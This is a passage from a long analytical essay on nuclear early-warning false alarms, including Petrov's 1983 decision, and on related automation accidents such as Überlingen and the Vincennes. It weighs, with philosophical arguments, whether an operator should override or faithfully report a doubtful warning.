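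Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, apparently did believe an alarm. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, writes in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, but he asked for confirmation before calling the president. Odom rang again to report 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates places this in November 1979, while the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better, because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. NORAD had reported within three minutes that day that it had no detections, but the news seems to have taken far longer to reach Brzezinski.

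The best American example of an individual departing from procedure is much less famous. On 3 October 1979 one of three radars on the West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land in the sea 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom was on the threat assessment call, and in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) he describes wondering how to use the four or five minutes that remained. Technically, he writes, the Pentagon's duty officer should have started a call that would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but held back, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected the decaying rocket body that Hart and Goldwater list. The officer did use his judgement against the rule, but he was again persuaded by a missing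 confirmation, and senior officers were already on the line.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators reported an unidentified missile. It was a rocket that American and Norwegian scientists had launched from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. As in March 1980, when a Soviet training launch led to a conference, the warning came from a real launch that was not part of an attack.

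Russian planners had considered an attack that would open with one American submarine missile exploding at high altitude to blind their radars before the main attack arrived. A single missile could therefore signal an attack, even though it might seem less like one than Petrov's five. Bruce Blair says in Frontline's *Russian Roulette* that the Russian military always took an unidentified launch from those waters seriously because American submarines patrolled there. The scientists had notified Russia, along with more than 30 other countries, but nobody passed the notice to the radar operators.

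The general on duty was the person best placed to override the alert, but according to FAS's *Strategic Command and Control*, he decided to send it to the highest levels. The alarm ended when further tracking showed the rocket flying towards the Arctic island of Spitsbergen and away from Russia. The radar had worked properly, but its operators needed a few more minutes of data to see where the rocket was going.

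What happened above the general in the chain of command is uncertain. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) presents the rival accounts. President Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and followed the rocket's path with his generals. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Joseph Cirincione, another American writer, writes that Yeltsin refused his officers' advice to launch, but he introduces that advice with the words "we believe".

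Podvig thinks the alarm probably didn't get past the command centre of the early-warning army, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. Both the president and the warning forces stood to gain from a dramatic story. Russia was fighting badly in Chechnya and wanted to remind the West of its nuclear arsenal, while the officers who ran the radars were trying to keep the Strategic Missile Forces from taking over parts of their system. These motives don't prove that the scene was staged, and Podvig relies partly on unnamed insiders. But the sceptical account fits what he found about Soviet procedure, and even if the dramatic account is true, there is little evidence that Yeltsin overruled anybody.

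### A false alarm obeyed and a correct one overridden

On 23 March 2003, the system of an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait classified an approaching aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Unlike the missile-warning officers, who had other sensors to consult, the crew had almost no other information to check the classification against. They fired and killed both airmen aboard the aircraft, a British Tornado returning to base from Iraq.

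The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found several causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world rather than those Iraq might have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge, had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had no direct access to wider information about aircraft in the area. They had about a minute to decide, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

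The board also found that the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Overriding the alarm would therefore probably have saved two lives, but that choice looks easy only in hindsight, because waiting might have killed the crew if the missile had been real.

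The crew's commanders could have done the base-rate calculation before the war and required a second source of identification before anyone fired. The crew had only one minute and could not have worked it out from the screen. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later compared some 41,000 coalition flights in the war with nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft passing so many batteries, even a tiny rate of misclassification would lead to friendly aircraft being shot down. On 2 April another Patriot shot down an American Navy jet and killed its pilot.

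The automated warning was correct in the collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging at the same height. Both had a system that detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, coordinates with the other plane's system so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. A Swiss air traffic controller, working alone, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. As the plane started down, its collision system instructed the crew to climb.

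The Tupolev's crew had to choose between the controller's instruction and their warning system's. On the cockpit recording, one pilot points out that the system said "climb" and another replies that the controller is guiding them down. Learmount, in his account of the flight recorders, notes that the controller repeated his instruction seven seconds later and that this may have strengthened the crew's decision to descend. They also ignored a later command from the system to increase their climb. The Boeing's crew had obeyed their own system at once and were also descending. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the crash killed all 69 people on the airliner and both pilots of the cargo plane.

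Overriding the alarm was dangerous here in a way that it is not in missile warning, because the system had already directed the other aircraft to descend on the assumption that the Tupolev would climb. A crew that disobeyed was therefore likely to steer into the plane it was trying to avoid. The German investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, stressed that the system's design requires crews to follow such a command, even against an instruction from air traffic control. The controller could not correct for the crew's override because he did not know what the two systems had ordered.

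The Tupolev's pilots had conflicting orders and about half a minute to act, and they trusted the controller over the automated command. It would be unfair to call them simply stubborn. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators found the international rules on these commands ambiguous, so that regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently. The investigators also criticised the Swiss air traffic service's training and safety management.

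### Correct data misread on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. The crew identified it as an F-14 fighter diving towards the ship, but it was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus that was climbing with 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

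Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation found that Aegis, the ship's combat system, did not mistake the airliner for a fighter, although popular accounts sometimes blame it for doing so. The system's recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily at an ordinary speed for an airliner and transmitting a civilian identification code. An operator had also reported a military code. Fogarty concluded that the operator had left his equipment trained on the airport, where it probably picked up a military plane on the ground. Others then called out that the aircraft was descending, although the recordings showed it climbing.

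The displays did make that mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain showed where the aircraft was but not its altitude. That appeared as a number on a smaller readout, which didn't show whether it was rising or falling, so somebody had to compare successive numbers in the middle of a gun battle. Later analysts also pointed out that the system had given the airliner a new track number and reused its old one for a distant American military aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received the military aircraft's data.

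Rogers could have avoided the disaster by relying more on the system. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if the system's data had been his only source. Rogers relied on what he was told by his crew, who expected an attack because they were already in a fight and intelligence reports had warned of F-14s at Bandar Abbas. Fogarty thought that stress and unconscious distortion of the data had played a major part.

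The captain of a nearby frigate, David Carlson, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft to be no threat because it was climbing, flying slowly and not using fighter radar, and because F-14s had no record of attacking ships. He was right, and he had reasoned much as Petrov did, but from correct data. However, Carlson's ship was not the one under fire, and he had no means of stopping Rogers in time. Two experienced officers reached opposite conclusions about the same aircraft, which is a problem for a strategy that depends on the judgement of whoever is in charge.

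### What the record can prove

Three of the four sensor alarms in the Chatham House study by Lewis and colleagues don't support its claim that individuals prevented nuclear use by breaking protocol. In November 1979 the procedures worked, in June 1980 officers followed them for too long, and in 1995 the duty general passed the alert on. In the fourth case, Petrov may have broken a rule, but he was probably not the only safeguard against a launch. The claim fits some other crises better, such as the one aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 in 1962. The study doesn't list the Pentagon officer of October 1979, whose actions would have supported its claim.

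A deeper problem is that the list could hardly have included a fatal mistake. If a country has ten dangerous false alarms and its operators have a 99% chance of catching each one, it has a 90% chance of surviving all ten. If they have only a 70% chance of catching each one, its chance of surviving is about 3%. In either case, any survivors would see ten successes out of ten. Their survival may be evidence that the operators were good, because good operators make survival more likely, but philosophers disagree about when that inference is sound. Even if it is sound, the evidence is weak, because operators who failed half the time would still catch four alarms in a row about once in 16 tries.

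Mistakes that leave survivors are a better guide to how often people misjudge alarms. A missile attack conference called over a false alarm would have alarmed the president without killing anyone, yet none of the 147 possibly threatening detections in 1979 and early 1980 led to such a conference. If those detections were all independent and equally difficult to assess, a failure rate above about 2% would be unlikely. Most were probably easy, though, and groups of officers with several sensors assessed them. The figure is therefore encouraging about group assessment with several sensors, but it has little bearing on one person with one screen.

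Accident reports have the opposite bias because they leave out cases that ended safely, such as pilots who obeyed a collision-avoidance command and flew on, or air-defence crews who doubted a classification and did not fire. The Patriot, Überlingen and Vincennes cases therefore show how obeying, overriding or misreading an automated system can kill people, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

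Secrecy distorts the nuclear record further. The public did not know about the alarm of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published Brown's memo in 2012, and Odom's account of October 1979 appeared only in the Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Brown told Carter that the Pentagon should be "brutally honest internally" but make its repairs with as little publicity as possible. In a 1979 State Department note, the adviser Marshall Shulman wrote that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. An alarm that reaches the public directly, like the one in Hawaii in 2018, is much harder to hide. Lewis and colleagues warn that the lack of known incidents in China and North Korea is not evidence that none have happened.

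Until June 1980, NORAD did not log false messages from its own computers, which its spokesmen guessed came two or three times a year. Counting these unrecorded dismissals would add to the operators' successes, but hidden near-disasters would count against them, so nobody can say whether a full record would make operators look more or less reliable. According to RAND, the research organisation, the United States does not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

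Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House study, has argued in later work that people mistake luck for control. He attributes a good outcome to control if the practices meant to prevent a disaster did prevent it, and to luck if the disaster failed to happen for some other reason, including a breakdown of those practices. Brown concluded from the November 1979 false alarm that the system corrects its errors before they spread. That is a claim of control, and the separate sensor lines support it. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist cited by the National Security Archive, was less reassured, because officers might have gone further if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the false alarm or if relations had been worse. No safeguard ruled out a test that day, so its absence was luck in Pelopidas's sense.

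If the Chatham House claim is true and people prevented nuclear war by disobeying their instructions, then under Pelopidas's distinction the world was lucky in who was on duty, because following the instructions would have led to disaster. That would be a reason to rewrite the instructions, since the next officer may obey them. Lewis and colleagues seem to recognise the problem, since they ask how long judgement can keep favouring caution.

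In practice, control and luck are hard to tell apart. The duty officer of October 1979 skipped a call that the procedure required because a second radar had not confirmed the first, and the whole American system rests on such confirmation. If the Pentagon had trained its officers to reason this way, his decision was a form of control. To be confident of that, one would need to know whether the other officers who worked at his desk would have done the same.

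## Whether the operator ought to override

The Pentagon officer who skipped a required call in October 1979 was right about the alarm, but that alone does not show that he ought to have skipped it. He had to choose before anyone knew whether the missile was real. People who praise Stanislav Petrov often reason backwards from the outcome. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes him as having defied military protocol and repeats a verdict that his was "the most important decision of all time". A moral argument for overriding has to work without knowing how things turned out. A simple version has four premises:

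1. The operator has good reason to think the warning false.
2. Acting on the warning could cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse.
3. Nobody else can correct the error in time.
4. A person in that position ought to prevent the catastrophe.

If all four are true, the operator ought to override the warning. But each is true only in some cases, and "override" covers several acts that need different justifications.

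### Testing the premises

An operator who puts the chance of an attack at 50% has no more reason to think the warning false than true. He has good reason to argue that the evidence is too weak for a launch, which required a probability of 91% in the earlier invented example, but he is not entitled to tell anyone that the alarm is false.

The premise about catastrophe is true of launching missiles, but reporting an alarm leads to catastrophe only if the people who receive the report launch without much further thought. *The Officer's Dilemma*, a classroom exercise published in 2026 by the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation in New York, describes an imaginary country where reporting an alert triggers an automatic retaliatory strike. An alarm sounds, the radar data are uncertain, and protocol requires the duty officer to report the alert at once. Students vote on whether to report it.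 Their teacher then reveals that Petrov faced "this exact scenario".

According to Podvig, Petrov faced no such dilemma, because several command centres stood between him and any launch. Petrov said he also telephoned headquarters, which is not among the students' two options. The exercise also undermines its own dilemma, because after 10 to 15 minutes the system operates as if a strike is under way, so the officer's silence might not prevent retaliation. It would be better for him to report that the alarm looks false, but the students cannot vote for that.

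Petrov believed that nobody could correct his mistake. Cunliffe (2022), a scholar of international relations, replies that one of his superiors might well have reached the same decision. Both could be right, since what a person ought to do depends on what he can reasonably believe at the time, and Petrov knew little about the procedure above him. Still, an operator should be wary of believing that everything depends on him, because that belief seems to excuse almost anything he does. It also applies to dismissing an alarm, since if nobody can correct a false confirmation in time, perhaps nobody can correct a false dismissal either.

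Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, imagines a researcher whose computer screening finds a promising malaria drug but flags possible side effects. He thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the drug on, because many later stages of development exist to find such dangers. By the same reasoning, an operator should pass on a doubtful alarm if his superiors will check it. But their checks may be weaker than drug trials, which produce new evidence, because three command centres may all study data from the same satellite. Armstrong also makes an exception for rare, extreme disasters, because institutions have little experience of them and prepare for them badly.

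Almost everyone agrees that a person should prevent a nuclear war if he can, but people disagree about what he may do to prevent one and how sure he must be that he is not helping an attacker instead.

### Four different acts

An operator who doubts an alarm can do four things, and each needs more justification than the one above it in this table.

| Act | What his superiors learn | What would justify it |
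|---|---|---|
| Report the alarm with a doubt | The alarm and his reasons for doubting it | Any honest doubt |
| Report it as false while unsure | The alarm, but not how unsure he is | Good reason to fear that they would treat a doubt as confirmation |
| Say nothing | Nothing from him | Good reason to fear that any report would set off an irreversible response |
| Refuse to carry out a response | That he disagrees with a decision they have already made | Strong evidence that the alarm is false, or that the response would be wrong even if it were real |

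Much of the disagreement about Petrov comes from confusing staying silent with reporting a malfunction. *Petrov Day 2024* (2024), an essay on the virtues he might stand for, says that he decided not to call his superiors, so it praises him for staying silent. If he telephoned them and reported a malfunction, his decision is easier to defend, because they could question his report.

The best-known case of refusing a response is Vasily Arkhipov's. In Cunliffe's account, American destroyers were harassing the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba in October 1962, and the submarine was too deep to receive radio messages from Moscow. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed that a world war had already started and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov, the deputy commander of the submarine flotilla, vetoed the launch. According to *Petrov Day 2024*, the officers could not launch without unanimous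 approval. If so, Arkhipov was using a power the procedure gave him as it was meant to be used, rather than mutinying.

A crew member in a missile silo who receives a launch order has usually seen none of the sensor data, and for all he knows, better-informed people have confirmed the attack. He may still refuse because he believes killing millions of civilians would be wrong even in response to a real attack. That is a serious argument, but it doesn't depend on whether the alarm is false.

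### What the operator owes his superiors and his country

The officer at a satellite centre sees the output of one kind of sensor. His superiors may have a radar track, an intercepted message or news of troop movements that he does not know about. Someone who knows that he lacks much of the evidence should be slow to act on his own conclusion. This is a strong reason not to stay silent about an alarm he doubts, because silence would deprive better-informed people of the little he knows. He can still report his doubt, which they can combine with their other evidence.

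Petrov's superiors also lacked some of his evidence, because none of them had spent their working days adjusting the warning software. *Petrov Day 2024* suggests the term "epistemic responsibility" for the ability to recognise when one's own grounds are probably better than another person's, and to argue for them. Arguing is the right standard here because it leaves the other person free to disagree.

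A harder objection is that a duty officer's job is to report, and nobody has given him the authority to decide between war and peace. *A posthumous honor for the man who saved the world* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018) quotes Beatrice Fihn, a campaigner for the United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons, as saying that Petrov had faced "a choice that no person should have to make" and that no one person should have that kind of control over everyone's lives. Fihn was arguing for abolishing the weapons, but her principle also counts against an officer who slants his report to get the response he prefers, since he takes that control for himself.

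The reply is that the leaders' authority to decide on war does not give them a right to false advice. An officer who declines to confirm an alarm he doesn't believe leaves the decision to them and gives them better evidence for making it. Cunliffe goes further and argues that Petrov and Arkhipov made the military machine work rather than defying it, because managing defective technology was part of the job of its human "cogs". This fits Arkhipov's veto well but Petrov less well, since Cunliffe also writes that Petrov ignored a protocol requiring him to report at once. If Petrov's job included judging alarms, he defied nobody by dismissing one, but if his instructions limited him to the computer readouts, dismissing the alarm was better than following them.

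Dismissing an alarm could also leave the country undefended. An officer who dismisses a real attack fails the people he is on duty to protect, and they have a stronger claim on him than strangers do. In the Carnegie Council's exercise, students consider whether "risking national destruction" is more moral than "risking global annihilation". That choice exaggerates what reporting the alarm could save, because retaliation would not stop the warheads. But a country that learns of an attack too late loses the chance to shelter its people and protect its leaders and forces. That loss is a strong reason not to hide an alarm, but a much weaker reason not to delay an irreversible launch if enough forces would survive to retaliate later. Deterrence requires an enemy to expect retaliation, but it doesn't require any officer to vouch for an alarm he doubts.

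### A rule of faithful reporting

Even if one officer would do better by departing from his instructions, a warning service might do better if none of its officers did. Rule-consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) gives four reasons why even someone who cares only about results should normally follow rules rather than calculate the best act each time:

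- People often don't know what the consequences of their acts will be.
- Finding out can cost more than is at stake.
- They make mistakes in the calculation, especially if they are biased or in a hurry.
- Others cannot trust someone who would lie or break a promise whenever it seemed best.

The effort of gathering information matters little when the stakes are nuclear war, but the other reasons apply strongly to an officer with three minutes. Trust matters most over a career of alarms. If headquarters knows that its officers suppress alarms they disbelieve, it cannot tell whether a night without reports means that no alarm sounded or that an officer dismissed one. Philosophers disagree about whether trust in society would collapse if everyone acted by calculating consequences. Trust in a warning service is more fragile, because the service exists to produce reports that others can rely on.

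The usual reply is that good rules have exceptions for disasters. *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* (Woollard, 2022) discusses Brad Hooker's version of rule-consequentialism, which includes a duty to prevent disaster that overrides ordinary prohibitions such as the one against lying. How bad the disaster must be depends on the rule. Hooker thinks it takes much less to justify breaking a promise than seriously injuring someone, and he considers a single death enough of a disaster to justify a soldier in deserting his post. By that standard, an officer could break almost any reporting rule to prevent a mistaken nuclear war.

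Every missile alarm carries a risk of disaster, whether officers believe a false one or dismiss a real one. If they could depart from the rule whenever the stakes were high enough, they could do so every time, and the rule would have no effect. The exception has to be much narrower, allowing an officer to mislead his superiors only if a truthful report would probably set off an irreversible response and he has no time to prevent that by explaining himself.

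"Probably" is vague, and Woollard argues that such vagueness counts in favour of Hooker's theory, since people would struggle to learn a moral code with an exact cut-off for every case. That may be true of morality in general, but an officer on duty would have only minutes to decide which side of the line his case falls on, which is a reason for his service to discuss likely cases in training.

An officer who doubts an alarm but leaves out the doubt is not reporting faithfully, so the case for faithful reporting doesn't show that he should simply relay the computer's output. A rule requiring him to report both the alarm and his doubt would answer most of the argument for discretion without asking superiors to trust an officer who hides things from them.

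### Reporting certainty at 50-50

Petrov told the BBC that he was never absolutely sure the alert was false, but he reported a malfunction. Admirers disagree about whether this was honest, and about whether honesty was what mattered. In 2023 the forum LessWrong, whose members mark the anniversary each year, asked its users to choose the most important virtue of the day. *Petrov Day Retrospective, 2023* (2023) reports that 57% of the 252 respondents chose avoiding actions that noticeably raise the chance of destroying civilisation, while 11% chose accurately reporting what one believes and how strongly. The organisers spent less than ten minutes on the options, so the poll shows that users disagreed but is weak evidence of anything else.

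One user argued in the discussion under *Petrov Day Retrospective, 2023* that accurate reporting was the virtue Petrov actually displayed. Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm support this reading, but his estimate of 50-50 odds counts against it. If he was that unsure, an accurate report would have been that he could not tell.

Exaggerating confidence that an alarm is false can do harm because superiors combine the officer's report with other evidence. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 50% chance of an attack but sounds so certain of a false alarm that headquarters puts the chance at 1%. A radar then detects something 20 times as likely in an attack as in a false alarm. Headquarters will now put the chance of an attack at about 17%, but with an honest report it would have been about 95%.

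Much depends on how the officer's report will be understood by its recipients. If a form offers only "attack" and "no attack", and everyone understands the second to mean "I do not recommend a response", an officer who thinks there is a 50% chance of an attack can honestly tick "no attack". But if he tells headquarters that the equipment has malfunctioned, he is stating as fact something he only suspects. He could instead say that the satellite picture shows no missile, that five is a strange number of missiles for an attack, and that he cannot confirm the attack. This takes a few seconds longer and tells his superiors everything he knows.

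An officer who puts the odds of a real attack at 50-50 may therefore claim certainty only if an honest "I can't tell" would probably lead to a launch. Petrov may have thought he was in that position. He told the BBC that nobody would have said a word against a report of an attack, but he did not say how they would have treated a report that he was unsure. If Podvig's account of the safeguards above Petrov is right, an honest answer would have been safe. If Petrov did exaggerate his certainty, that was reasonable given what he believed, but it would be a bad habit for a warning service to teach its officers.

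### Changing the case of 1983

If Petrov's screen had shown five hundred missiles, he would have lost his best reason for doubt, because he expected an American attack to look like that. He could still have pointed out that the satellites had a record of faults and that radar could not yet have detected anything, but he could not reasonably have called the alarm false. A huge attack on the screen may still be imaginary, as in November 1979, but an officer with no other sensors to consult would have to report it as possible and wait.

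If radar had confirmed the five missiles, two different kinds of sensor would have agreed, although the small number would still have been odd. To keep disbelieving them, Petrov would have needed evidence of a common cause, such as a test signal feeding both systems. *Petrov Day 2024* praises the steadfastness of a person who alone blocks a dangerous act, but warns that it can turn into stubbornness and advises being less stubborn when the stakes are low. In missile warning the stakes are always high, so a better test is whether new evidence can still change the officer's mind.

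Petrov would have had little reason to override the alarm if a superior had had half an hour to check it. He could have reported his odds and his reasons without settling the question himself, and he would have had less excuse for overstating his confidence. If a report automatically triggers retaliation, as in the Carnegie Council's exercise, the same evidence could justify calling the alarm false, or even keeping quiet if that would actually stop the launch.

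An officer at Petrov's desk who thought every alarm was false would have made the same telephone call and been right. But he would also have made it if the system had reported five hundred missiles or if the attack had been confirmed, so headquarters could learn nothing about this alarm from his call. His superiors should ignore him. The argument for overriding also requires, first of all, that the officer have a good reason to believe the alarm is false, and he has none.

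### The unilateralist's curse

When several people can each do something on their own, whoever does it is likely to have misjudged it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the value of the prize. In their model, nobody is selfish or biased. Each person estimates the value of an initiative with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single person wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

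The curse also applies to blocking. Suppose five officers judge an alarm independently, and each is right 90% of the time.

| Rule for launching | Launch on a false alarm | No launch in a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Any one officer can order it | 41% | 0.001% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |

If any one of the five officers can launch alone, the most alarmed officer determines the outcome, whereas if any one can block a launch alone, the most doubtful officer does. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two cases as formally equivalent with the sign reversed, and Armstrong concludes that people who can each block a project should raise their estimate of its benefit.

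The mathematics is symmetrical, but in the earlier invented example, launching on a false alarm was ten times as bad as failing to launch in a real attack. On a calm day, when fewer than 1% of alarms are real, requiring all five officers to agree has an expected loss of about 40 units per alarm, compared with 850 for a majority vote. In the crisis, when about half of alarms are real, the majority vote does better, with an expected loss of about 480 compared with 2,000. Letting any one officer launch is by far the worst rule in both cases. These figures assume that the officers' errors are independent, which may not hold for five people looking at the same screen. Even so, they support giving many people a veto in ordinary times, and they show that the blocker's curse can increase losses in a crisis.

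Whether the unilateralist's curse counts against Petrov depends on what he could do alone. If any confirmation from his post would have led to a launch, confirming the alarm was the unilateral act, and the curse was a reason not to do it. If his silence would have kept the warning from everyone else, the curse was a reason not to stay silent. In neither case was it a reason to hide his doubts from his superiors. Sharing information and reasoning is the first remedy that Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

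"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers two remedies for cases where people can't share information or still disagree afterwards. The first is to assume that your own estimate is the extreme one and correct for it. In a version of the paper's model, someone should go ahead only if the estimated benefit is above 0.54 when two people could act, and above 1 when four could. This correction is hard to make while an alarm is sounding. The second is a norm of deference, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Someone who can't consult the others might imagine a majority vote among them and follow the result.

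This advice would have been awkward for Petrov. He told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and that any of them would have raised the alarm. By his account, he would have lost the vote. But the model assumes that everyone makes an independent judgement about the common good. Colleagues who would confirm an alarm because the computer told them to add no judgement of their own, so their imagined votes deserve little weight.

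Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War although most people with access to it presumably thought he should not. They suggest that the imagined vote might include outsiders, and that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists Petrov beside Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman as people whose unilateral acts did great good, and argues that pressure to conform is already strong enough. That is plausible for a military warning centre, where training and punishment both discourage dissent, and it is a reason to make doubt easier to express. Petrov is a questionable example, though, because his superiors could overrule his report, so it was hardly unilateral.

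### Moral luck

A second officer with Petrov's training and reasons might make the same call on a night when five real missiles are on the way. Most people would judge him more harshly than Petrov, although the two differ only in something neither could control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes this as a conflict between everyday judgements and the Control Principle, which holds that we can morally assess people only for what depends on factors under their control. Under that principle, the two officers deserve the same assessment. *Petrov Day 2024* disagrees, saying that Petrov and Arkhipov would have been less virtuous if they had been wrong.

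The philosopher Michael Zimmerman keeps part of both views by holding that people can be responsible for more without being more blameworthy. The second officer would be responsible for a failed warning and Petrov would not, but if the decision was reasonable for one, it was reasonable for the other. This seems right. In most jobs a good outcome is some evidence of good judgement, so people have a reason to look at results. Missile warning is an exception, because a lazy officer who dismissed every alarm so far would have done as well as a careful one, and only their reasons would distinguish them.

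Besides luck in outcomes, the philosopher Thomas Nagel recognised luck in the circumstances people face and in the kind of people they are. Both affected Petrov's case. Cunliffe writes that Petrov was covering for a sick colleague that night, and Petrov told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that "they were lucky it was me on shift". If such luck cancels moral credit, as the Control Principle seems to imply, hardly anyone deserves credit for anything, since nobody chooses their own upbringing. Most philosophers try to avoid that conclusion. Petrov can still deserve credit for reasoning well with the abilities he had, even if he was on duty only because a colleague was ill.

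### Duty, or more than duty

Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is morally good but goes beyond duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) traces the modern discussion to a 1958 essay by J. O. Urmson, who argued that some heroic acts are good to do but not wrong to leave undone. Archer, in *Heroic Supererogation*, retells two of Urmson's examples. A doctor who stays with his patients in a city struck by plague does his duty where most others would flee. A soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades does more than anyone could demand of him. On one common view, such an act is not a duty because the sacrifice is so great.

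Petrov resembles the doctor more than the soldier. Assessing alarms was his job, and dismissing this one put his life at no greater risk than confirming it would have. He did risk punishment, but even Hooker, who wants to limit moral obligations, accepts that they can include extreme self-sacrifice when nothing else would save a significant proportion of humanity. If the argument's four premises had all been true, Petrov would have had a duty to override the alarm, even if it required great personal sacrifice. If others could still have caught the error, he had the more ordinary duty to report what he knew.

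Petrov said, "That was my job." Archer points out that people who seem to have gone far beyond duty often talk this way. Daniel Inouye, an American officer who kept directing an attack in 1945 after a grenade shattered his arm, said that he had his job and his obligation. Observers may attribute this to modesty, or conclude that heroes understand morality better than other people do. Another explanation, which Archer takes from Vanessa Carbonell, is that people with more relevant knowledge can have more demanding duties. This fits Petrov well, since an officer who knows where the software is weak has a duty to speak up that a colleague without this knowledge lacks.

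*Petrov Day*, a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics, asks whether Petrov was a hero or an engineer who understood the limits of his equipment and did an important job properly, and whether someone who takes no action can be a hero. Petrov did act, since he made the call, and a person can do his duty heroically, as Urmson's doctor did. The post adds that the moral responsibility at such a moment may be more than we can expect anyone to bear. This is better read as an excuse than as a denial of the duty. An officer who confirmed the alarm because he was too frightened to think would have done the wrong thing, but most people would have little right to blame him.

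## The burden on the operator

Most missile-warning officers will never have to judge a convincing alarm, but they must all be ready for one on every shift. Researchers have rarely studied how this affects them. Most of the evidence comes from other jobs that combine long waits with sudden decisions, and from what a few operators later said about themselves.

### Long, uneventful watches

Bainbridge's point that people can concentrate on a quiet display for only about half an hour goes back to Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who studied why wartime radar operators missed submarines. For *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. Over a two-hour watch, they missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental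 Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) argues that such tasks are hard, so the misses can't simply be blamed on boredom in an easy job. People rate the tasks as mentally demanding and feel more stressed at the end than at the beginning.

A siren reduces the strain on the missile-warning officer because he doesn't have to notice the alarm himself. But he does have to think clearly as soon as it sounds, perhaps after ten hours in which nothing happened. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), a study of how people assign blame after accidents in automated systems, cites research in which pilots generally became less aware as automation increased.

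The officer is also responsible for an outcome he will probably never face. A surgeon who fears making a fatal mistake can take some reassurance from each successful operation, but a warning officer learns nothing from a quiet shift about how he would behave in an attack. Keeping the danger in mind must be tiring, but he is less prepared if he stops thinking about it.

### Minutes to decide

Petrov told the BBC that he knew every second of delay took time away from the Soviet leadership, yet he couldn't move and felt as if he were "sitting on a hot frying pan". In an interview that the Sun Journal published in 2004, he said his legs had felt like cotton and he had been in a stupor until his sense of duty took over. He had to control the room as well as assess the alarm. About 120 technicians and officers had jumped up and were looking towards his post, and he shouted into an intercom for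 them to sit down and get back to work. He told the Associated Press, in an interview that the Los Angeles Times carried, that his team was close to panic.

Freezing for a few seconds did no harm in his case. Stress can do more damage by making people settle on an answer too soon. For *Decision Making under Stress* (1987), the psychologist Giora Keinan gave students multiple-choice problems on a computer and led some to expect electric shocks. Those students more often answered before looking at all the options, and they looked through the options less systematically. An officer who reacted this way might confirm an alarm without looking at the satellite picture, or dismiss it for the first reason that came to mind. The students expected only a shock, so the experiment can't show how strong the effect would be at a warning post.

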